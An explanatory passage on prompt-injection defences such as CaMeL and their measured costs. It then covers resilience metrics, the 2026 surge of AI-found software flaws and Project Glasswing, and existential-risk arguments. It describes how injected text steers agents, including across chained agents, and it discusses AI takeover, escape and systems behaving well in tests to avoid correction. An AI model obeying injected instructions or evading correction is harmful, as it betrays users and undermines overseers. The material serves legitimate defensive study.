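The best known of these designs is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model plans actions from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

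Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model turns this into a short program, roughly as follows:

```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("find Bob's address", message)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
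```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an address. If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model cannot add one. Untrusted text may influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but it cannot add a new step, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

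An injection could also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would send the message there. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original proposal. CaMeL deals with it by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The attacker's address inherits the untrusted tag of the email it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its inputs and their tags. A policy might permit emails to known addresses and ask the user about any other.

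CaMeL checks these policies one call at a time and only while the program is running. It therefore has no natural way to enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the complete plan against such rules before anything runs.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test for prompt injection. They ran each of the 16 ordinary tasks three times and tried nine attacks on each task. They left out attack runs that did not finish.

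| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policies on, CaMeL stopped all 622 attacks. The division between two models stopped all but five without them, so the policies blocked only the last 0.8%, and they kept the agent from doing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the measure. The policies barely change the number of attacks prevented, but someone who wants a guarantee about where money can go would consider them the point of the design. Sixteen tasks are a small sample, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

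Most of the attacks were also fairly easy for this kind of design to block. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for that task would never contain. Even so, two of these attacks succeeded with the policies off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and the agent could follow the attacker's instructions without departing from its plan.

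Other tests had similar results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using an attacker that revised its injections after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without data policies and found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models write better plans, so this loss may keep shrinking.

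Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put CaMeL at one end of a range of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so injections in the data cannot affect it, but it can do little more than a menu could. In a less strict design, the agent sends each file to a separate model that may answer only whether the file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst be miscounted as an invoice. CaMeL is more flexible because it writes a new program for each request, but it needs a more complex system to keep that program safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current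 models can offer any reliable guarantee, and advise developers to choose the narrowest design that does the job.

### A safe system around a model that fails

CaMeL does not require the quarantined model to resist injections. The model could follow every one of them, a prevention rate of zero, and still be unable to send an email. A machine-learning researcher who tested only that model would correctly report that it was unsafe, while a security engineer who tested the whole system would correctly report that it withstood the attacks.

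Muruaga tested his design on the assumption that the model had already failed. He inserted the attacker's command directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate action. His checks reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

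In the same test, attempts to manipulate data or actions still succeeded 12.1% of the time with the limit in place, down from 90.5%, and attempts at destruction succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 38.6%. Some harmful actions look just like the work the user asked for. Garby and colleagues had this problem with their own system, which resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a text file said, and the attacker had replaced the text. Tracking where data came from can't prevent such an attack, because the user has asked the agent to trust that source.

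### Where the measure breaks

How tightly damage is bounded depends on an agent's permissions, which tend to grow. People grant an agent more access to get a task done and seldom take it back, which is known as permissions creep. CaMeL's results suggest why this would happen. A firm whose agent finishes 18 tasks with the policies on and 32 with them off has an obvious reason to loosen them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who face constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, which supports this last point.

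Security engineers reply that permissions should expire. In Muruaga's design, they last for one session and cover only the task that the user declared at the start. Garby and colleagues allow exceptions, but the program has to state each one explicitly so that an auditor can find it. These measures work well against forgotten permissions but less well against careless ones. Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from granting exceptions freely, and Ma and Schmid list overly coarse policies among the failures their design cannot prevent.

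A limit on each failure also does little to limit the total loss. If an attacker found a wording that always worked on the email agent, a thousand messages at $500 each would cost the firm $500,000. A cumulative budget would stop that within one session, but Muruaga assumes an attacker who cannot operate across sessions. If 10,000 firms run the same agent with the same cap, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given week, their expected combined loss is $50,000, whether or not the breaches are independent. But if one flaw exposes every firm at once, they have a 1% chance of losing $5 million together that week, even though no firm exceeds its cap.

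Within a single system, too, limits on each part can fail to protect the whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and found that text one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next as a trusted instruction. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it, and every remaining success in their tests happened this way. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

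The security community's answer to harm across many firms is better defaults. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had adopted databases without protection, and that safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of prompt injection and wants developers to design for it now. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the default that spread for SQL injection was a complete fix, and prompt injection has no equivalent.

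Broad access is a harder problem because agents often need it to be useful. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. For two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. People delegate to avoid spelling everything out, so the most convenient requests are also the hardest to protect. *AgentDyn* (2026), a test with more open-ended tasks, found that all the defences it tried with GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of tasks completed.

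Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but could use false information on the screen to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan.

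Some security researchers, including Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, answer that useful agents can be narrow. Others try to limit agents without making them much less useful. *Kairos* (2026) describes checks at the boundary between the agent and the outside world. With one model, the protected agent completed 84.6% of tasks, compared with 87.0% for an unprotected one. In a separate test, attacks tailored to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without it. The defence stopped many more attacks with only a small drop in completed tasks, but the remaining success rate is still far too high by Willison's standard. For now, developers seem to have to choose between a strong guarantee for a limited agent and a good prevention rate for a capable one.

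The last difficulty is that some harms have no natural limit. Muruaga's budget requires someone to give each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 before the agent starts work. That is reasonable for a refund account, but there is no sensible score for a trade secret on which the whole business depends, or for an action that could kill people. When the information itself is dangerous, as with a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, there may be no tool to take away.

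The security community responds by withholding access altogether. Ma and Schmid's reference numbers let an agent handle a secret document without seeing its full contents, and a firm can set an agent's budget for irreversible actions to zero. David C says that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not be a good use for a language model. This is sound advice for a firm deciding whether to install an email agent. It protects less against a catastrophe that someone else's system could cause, because the firm would suffer the consequences even if it didn't use the technology.

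## Recovery time and resilience

Fast recovery gave the email firm its lowest expected loss from ordinary breaches, although it prevented none of them. Engineers who run large computer systems often favour fast recovery because they expect failures and want to restore service quickly. People who study AI's effects on whole societies have borrowed the idea and call it resilience, the ability of a system or society to keep working through a failure and recover from it.

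### Detection, repair and availability

Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of a failure until somebody notices it. Mean time to recover is the average time from the start of a failure until the system works normally again. (Some teams start the second clock only when they notice the failure, which makes their figures look better.) Availability, the share of time that a system works, depends on recovery time and on how long the system usually runs between failures:

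availability = time between failures / (time between failures + recovery time)

Suppose one system runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 48 hours to recover. Its availability is 1,000/1,048, or 95.4%. A second system runs for 100 hours between failures and recovers in one hour, for an availability of 100/101, or 99.0%. Over a year, the first system fails about eight times and is down for 401 hours, while the second fails about 87 times and is down for 87 hours. Someone who counts failures would rate the second system ten times worse, but users would probably prefer it because it is down for less time.

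These averages are easy to misread. Suppose a firm suffers ten breaches, detects nine of them after two hours and the tenth after 200 days. Its mean time to detect is about 482 hours. A firm that never found the tenth breach would report a mean of two hours, so better detection can make the figure worse. Availability also doesn't measure harm that outlasts the failure, such as a leaked trade secret.

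### The flood of AI-found flaws in 2026

A software flaw has a recovery time too. Somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. They then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. In 2026, AI sped up finding flaws far more than it sped up the other steps.

Public catalogues give each known flaw a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

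At a steady 1.4%, doubling the number of published flaws still doubles the number of exploited ones, and defenders have to respond to each exploited flaw. The percentage is also doubtful. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which would raise the number of published flaws without affecting the number exploited.

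Attackers act quickly once a flaw becomes public. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) reports that attackers tried 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. Defenders are much slower. The rating agency Moody's estimated that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. The three companies studied different sets of flaws, but the gap between a week and three months is too large for that to explain.

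*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes recent attacks on OpenEMR, free health records software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. After a batch of flaws in the software received CVE numbers on 8 November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so anyone relying on that catalogue would have counted no exploitation.

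### Two verdicts on Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the volunteers and companies that maintain it.

On Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November, the number of flaws falls at each step from discovery to patch. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of them about unchecked flaws, had acknowledged 3,635 and had released patches for 629.

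VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, calls the findings underwhelming largely because of how few flaws have been fixed. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

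The ledger and the dashboard come from the same company and have the same date, but they present progress very differently. Garrity (2026) recorded both counts two months earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Count | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |
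| Marked fixed, in the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |

At 15 fixes every two months, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the 4,866 open reports. At the dashboard's rate of 208 every two months, they would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports without a patch. The dashboard's rate is probably more accurate because it includes every patch that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied. Anthropic keeps the details of each flaw out of the ledger until the flaw's disclosure period ends. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger omits many fixes.

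Even on the dashboard's count, though, the backlog is growing. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a copy of the dashboard's text on an Openwall mailing list. By November they had patched 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether success means patching a larger share of flaws or reducing the backlog.

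Anthropic's favourable account rests mainly on its partners' repairs. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that neither public count includes such repairs, because companies patch their own products without reporting the fixes for Anthropic's ledger. The critics may therefore be missing a large part of the benefit, though outsiders can't check that part as they can the open-source work.

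The discovery count also has problems. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% true positives covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. In the September ledger, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Each false or exaggerated report takes time from someone who could be writing patches, so more discovery can lengthen recovery time for serious flaws.

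Only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic have been used in known attacks. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the count alone can't establish this, because it would also be low if Anthropic's reports had succeeded in getting the flaws patched before attackers could use them.

Much of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. Anthropic and VulnCheck could agree on how many flaws the models found and how many were patched. Anthropic itself calls patches a more reliable guide to impact than confirmed findings, but adds that they lag behind because they take a long time to create. The two would still have a factual disagreement about whether the repairs will catch up and whether attackers would have found the same flaws anyway. Neither publishes the most helpful figure, the time from a report until most users have installed the patch. Anthropic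 warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

### The case for resilience over restriction

The best-known argument for societal resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they want governments to focus on resilience rather than nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

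Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't always tell a malicious user from a legitimate one. A scammer and a marketing department can send identical requests for a persuasive email, so a model strict enough to refuse the scammer would also refuse the marketers. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter which model or person wrote the email.

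They also think restrictions will fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep the technology scarce. If the controls worked for a while, much of the economy would depend on a few models with the same weaknesses, and one attack could affect many systems, as worms did in the 2000s when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If someone then leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences.

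Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They estimate that restrictions can delay public access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They accept that a delay may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have far weaker defences than technology companies.

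The Glasswing figures complicate the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tends to favour defenders in cybersecurity because they can find and fix their flaws before attackers exploit them. So far, AI has mostly helped find flaws. At the current rate, open-source maintainers need years to clear their backlog, while attackers often need less than a week to exploit a flaw. The same figures also count against restriction as a substitute for repair. A delay of a few months does little good if the patches take years, except perhaps for the most serious flaws, which Anthropic's reviewers handle first.

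Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the US government handles badly. In their view, an order to a few AI companies is easier because the president can issue it alone and the burden falls on the companies. This is plausible, but it weakens their own proposal, since resilience may fail because nobody organises it, just as restrictions may fail because they are hard to enforce.

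### How a society adapts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines resilience more exactly, as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle in which it identifies a risk from AI, assesses possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. This is harder than similar cycles in climate policy because AI changes so quickly that a response may be out of date by the time anyone has measured its effects.

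Resilience differs from recovery time because a society may not want to return to its earlier state, whereas an engineer who repairs a server knows what state to restore. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) discusses this tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may change it. On a small scale, the curl project adapted when it could have coped by clearing its queue and carrying on as before. Cornelißen reports that it changed its rules in October and now takes reports of low and medium severity only in public, because there were too many to handle privately. Measuring recovery time would not register that change as an improvement, though it may well be one.

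Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends their method to AI companies' contributions, partly out of concern that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword. There is little evidence yet about what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

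Its examples also show how broadly "resilience" is now used. They include incident response for cyberattacks, which is recovery in the ordinary sense, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to prevent an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise use the word both for reducing the harm a shock causes and for making it less likely that the shock causes harm at all. A supporter of prevention could accept much of their programme, because they object mainly to defences that depend on controlling the model.

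### Competing meanings of AI resilience

By 2026 the term had spread well beyond this literature. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, collected views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree. To people who run backups, it means restoring a system after an agent has deleted something. To security teams it means treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and to governance teams it means having proof to show regulators. The disagreement matters more now that large sums depend on what the word means, including $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation.

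Other writers use "resilience" to describe people. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) defines it as a capacity to adapt to disruption and restore effective functioning while keeping core purposes and values, and applies this definition to workers whose jobs change. For *The Essays*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of experts which cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities people will need. A government could meet this standard even if its hospitals took months to patch their software.

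Most of these meanings can coexist, but two of them conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor list four groups of resilience policies. They say three of the groups would help whatever AI turns out to be, and these include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The fourth includes the open release of models, which makes powerful AI available to more defenders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "resilience" to mean a society's continued ability to contain an AI system that has escaped human control, however capable the system becomes. Open release could make containment much harder, so two officials who both promise more resilience could vote on opposite sides of a bill about open models.

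### Harms without a recovery

A system has a recovery time only if someone is left to repair it. Suppose one in every thousand failures of the two systems from the start of this section is permanent. The first system fails about eight times a year, so its chance of a permanent failure in that year is about 0.8%. The second, which has the better availability, fails about 87 times, so its chance is about 8.3%, or about ten times as high. Its average recovery time is also infinite, however quickly its engineers repair the other 999 failures in every thousand. For this reason, people who worry about human extinction, which would be permanent, object to resilience as a main strategy.

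The objection also applies to disasters short of extinction. A hospital can restore its records from a backup only if it has electricity, working networks and staff who can get to work. If one event disables all of these across a country, the recovery times that each hospital measured on its own no longer predict how long recovery will take. Widespread failure also leaves fewer outsiders to help.

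Resilience may make an unrecoverable event less likely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that a government may need to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, and that it can do so only if the public can bear the shutdown. If so, preparing for power cuts could reduce existential risk. The paper describes such measures as highly tractable compared with slowing AI or solving alignment. That seems optimistic, given how little governments have invested so far. Preparation also would not help against a system that nobody detects in time.

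Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They expect most harms from AI to resemble those of earlier technologies, which societies have survived and learned from. In the early days of the internet, for example, teenagers could bring down major websites. Better software and patching eventually reduced the danger without limits on who could own a computer. If restrictions on AI fail, a society that relied on them will suffer more than one that prepared for the failure.

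This disagreement would remain even if both sides adopted the same measure. Someone who thinks nearly all AI harms are recoverable will want short recovery times, but would accept that this goal is useless against extinction. Someone who expects an unrecoverable catastrophe can agree that faster patching helps hospitals. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether restrictions would prevent it.

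Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases and the other policies in their fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies cautiously, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently. That advice works for a funding programme or a regulation, which a government can reverse, but it is much weaker for the release of a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

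## Reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe

Much alignment work aims to make an unrecoverable outcome less likely. By this measure, a project's success is P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability of an existential catastrophe without the project and P₁ is the probability with it. The difference is likely to be tiny for any one project. For example, lowering the probability from 10% to 9.99% is a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which funders call a basis point. Better filters, tighter limits on damage and faster repairs count as success only if they lower P₁.

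An existential catastrophe does not have to kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the examples of a totalitarian world regime that never ends and a misaligned AI that takes over but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe should come first. He starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the greatest difference between the two wars, whereas most people see it between peace and the first war. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and only the second war would end human history.

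Bostrom then estimates what would be lost. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future could hold

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering the chance of losing those lives by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Settling space or creating digital minds would make the figure far larger. Bostrom concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends other than preventing such a catastrophe.

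The argument assumes that lives that never begin are a loss, and twice as many lives are worth twice as much. It also assumes that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the present danger. If every century instead carried a 20% risk of extinction, people who got through this century could expect about four more, and the future at stake would hold five billion lives. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points this century would then be worth 500,000 lives, compared with a trillion on Bostrom's figures. Someone who thinks the danger is great and permanent therefore has much less reason to accept his conclusion than someone who thinks it is great but temporary.

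*Beyond Existential Risk* agrees that the far future matters enormously but rejects maxipok. In its example, governments must decide whether to form a strong world government, which would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make every future century 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the world government because it counts only the 1% reduction in risk. Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that most of the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he concedes that the concept is less useful if many fall in between. The article argues that many may, since a permanent dictator could choose almost any kind of society. This objection seems strong against policies that concentrate power, but weaker against technical work that makes AI less likely to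 kill people and has few other effects.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future people count for nothing. The calculation values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person.

### What 0.01 percentage points might cost

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published an estimate made some years earlier. It divides what the AI safety community has cost by the risk it has removed:

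cost per 0.01 point = people × yearly cost per person × years ÷ (reduction in percentage points ÷ 0.01)

Every input is an assumption. The table's outer columns combine the ends of NunoSempere's ranges, and the middle column uses round numbers between them.

| Assumption | Cheapest case | Middle case | Most expensive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the community | 300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
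| Average years worked | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Total cost | $63 million | $1 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Cost per 0.01 point | $315,000 | $20 million | $10.5 billion |

The most expensive case costs over 30,000 times as much as the cheapest. The amount of risk removed, which is the hardest input to check, accounts for a factor of 200 in that difference. NunoSempere's simulation rarely combined all the extremes and gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. Its mean was about $94 billion, evidently because a few simulated cases removed almost no risk, at enormous cost per unit.

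In the middle case, if the catastrophe would otherwise kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, $20 million would save an expected 830,000 of them, at about $24 each. NunoSempere estimates that the cheapest way to save a life through ordinary charity costs about $5,000. In the most expensive case, reducing existential risk costs about $12,700 per life, so for people who care only about the living, whether it beats ordinary charity depends on which guesses in the table are right. For those who accept Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, it beats ordinary charity in every column.

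The table also assumes that the community has reduced the risk. NunoSempere counts only the benefits, but notes that people concerned about AI risk were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators. If the community raised the risk overall, there is no cost per unit of risk reduction to calculate. SoGive, which commissioned the estimate, suspected that the community might be smaller, cost more per person and have removed more risk than NunoSempere assumed. Some grantmakers still use such figures as rough thresholds.

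### Soares on what makes an AGI safe

Suppose one project stops chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice and saves 10,000 lives a year, while another lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Over a century, the first project saves a million lives, but on Bostrom's figures the second is worth a million times as much. If success is measured only by the chance of catastrophe, the first project scores zero unless it also lowers that chance.

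Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies similar reasoning to individual systems. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, he calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can) "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A regulator who wants residual risk below a tolerable level would find this absurd, because deploying a system at that limit would cause more than 500 million expected deaths.

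Soares does not recommend accepting such odds. He expects that an AGI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below certainty. He compares the problem to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer can run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time if the runs are independent. The comparison is loose, since nobody can deploy a dangerous AGI 10,000 times. Soares argues that people who knew how to reach even odds with a powerful system would already have solved most of the alignment problem, and could then lower the risk much further.

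The system must also be useful enough to end what Soares calls the acute risk period, the time during which someone could destroy the world with a misaligned AGI. Developers can already build AI that is too weak to destroy the world, and he does not count that as success. A narrow, well-contained agent would not satisfy him either, because somebody else could still build a dangerous system. He also wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, because he thinks a good future depends on it. Bostrom would also consider permanently giving up advanced technology a failure, since he lists permanent stagnation among the existential catastrophes.

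On this view, a lower attack success rate on today's chatbots matters only if the method will still work on far more capable systems. It might not, because those systems may work differently or may behave well during tests to avoid correction. But under Soares's standard, developers can get almost no credit for partial progress before they build the system he fears.

### Where alignment researchers disagree

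Many researchers do not share Soares's view. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree with it, since not every interview covered every topic. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacks the people most likely to side with Soares.

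Several experts feared something other than the takeover scenario. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that do not follow social and legal rules could destroy trust in banks and courts, much as a rumour can start a bank run. Daniel Filan imagined AI running the economy while humans live in something like a wildlife preserve. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover scenario, pointed out that language models had proved good at understanding what people mean. He thought an AI might still take over, but on a human's orders.

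Agreement on the total probability can hide these differences. Belrose supports open-source AI because it would spread power more widely. Someone who also gave a total of 6%, but put all of it on a takeover, might want to keep powerful models closed.

The experts also disagreed about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected it to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. This forecast affects how valuable progress on current models is. Adam Gleave called preventing toxic language "a great benchmark" for alignment. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical research, saying there had been no highly capable models to experiment on, but thought the best work was now empirical. The strongest systems are still language models, which so far supports the forecast of the seven and makes experiments on such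 models harder to dismiss.

A newer dispute concerns values more than forecasts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to build superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". As an invented example, suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, they gain expected years of life whenever 400 × (1 − p) is greater than 40, that is, whenever p is below 90%. By the measure in Bostrom's 2013 article, an 89% chance of extinction would be close to the worst possible gamble.

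*Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people alive today. Bostrom has not simply changed his mind, since he told readers he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance, only that it may form part of one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears being killed in an AI catastrophe himself, still calls the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. Jones also counts only people alive today, yet recommends heavy spending on safety. This is compatible with Bostrom's result because safety spending reduces people's consumption somewhat, while people may die during a long delay.

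### Decisive and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to treat everyday failures as more relevant to existential risk. It distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, large-scale events such as a superintelligence seizing control, from accumulating ones. In an accumulating catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

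Her example is set in 2040 and includes no single AI system that could have destroyed civilisation. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have many security flaws. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

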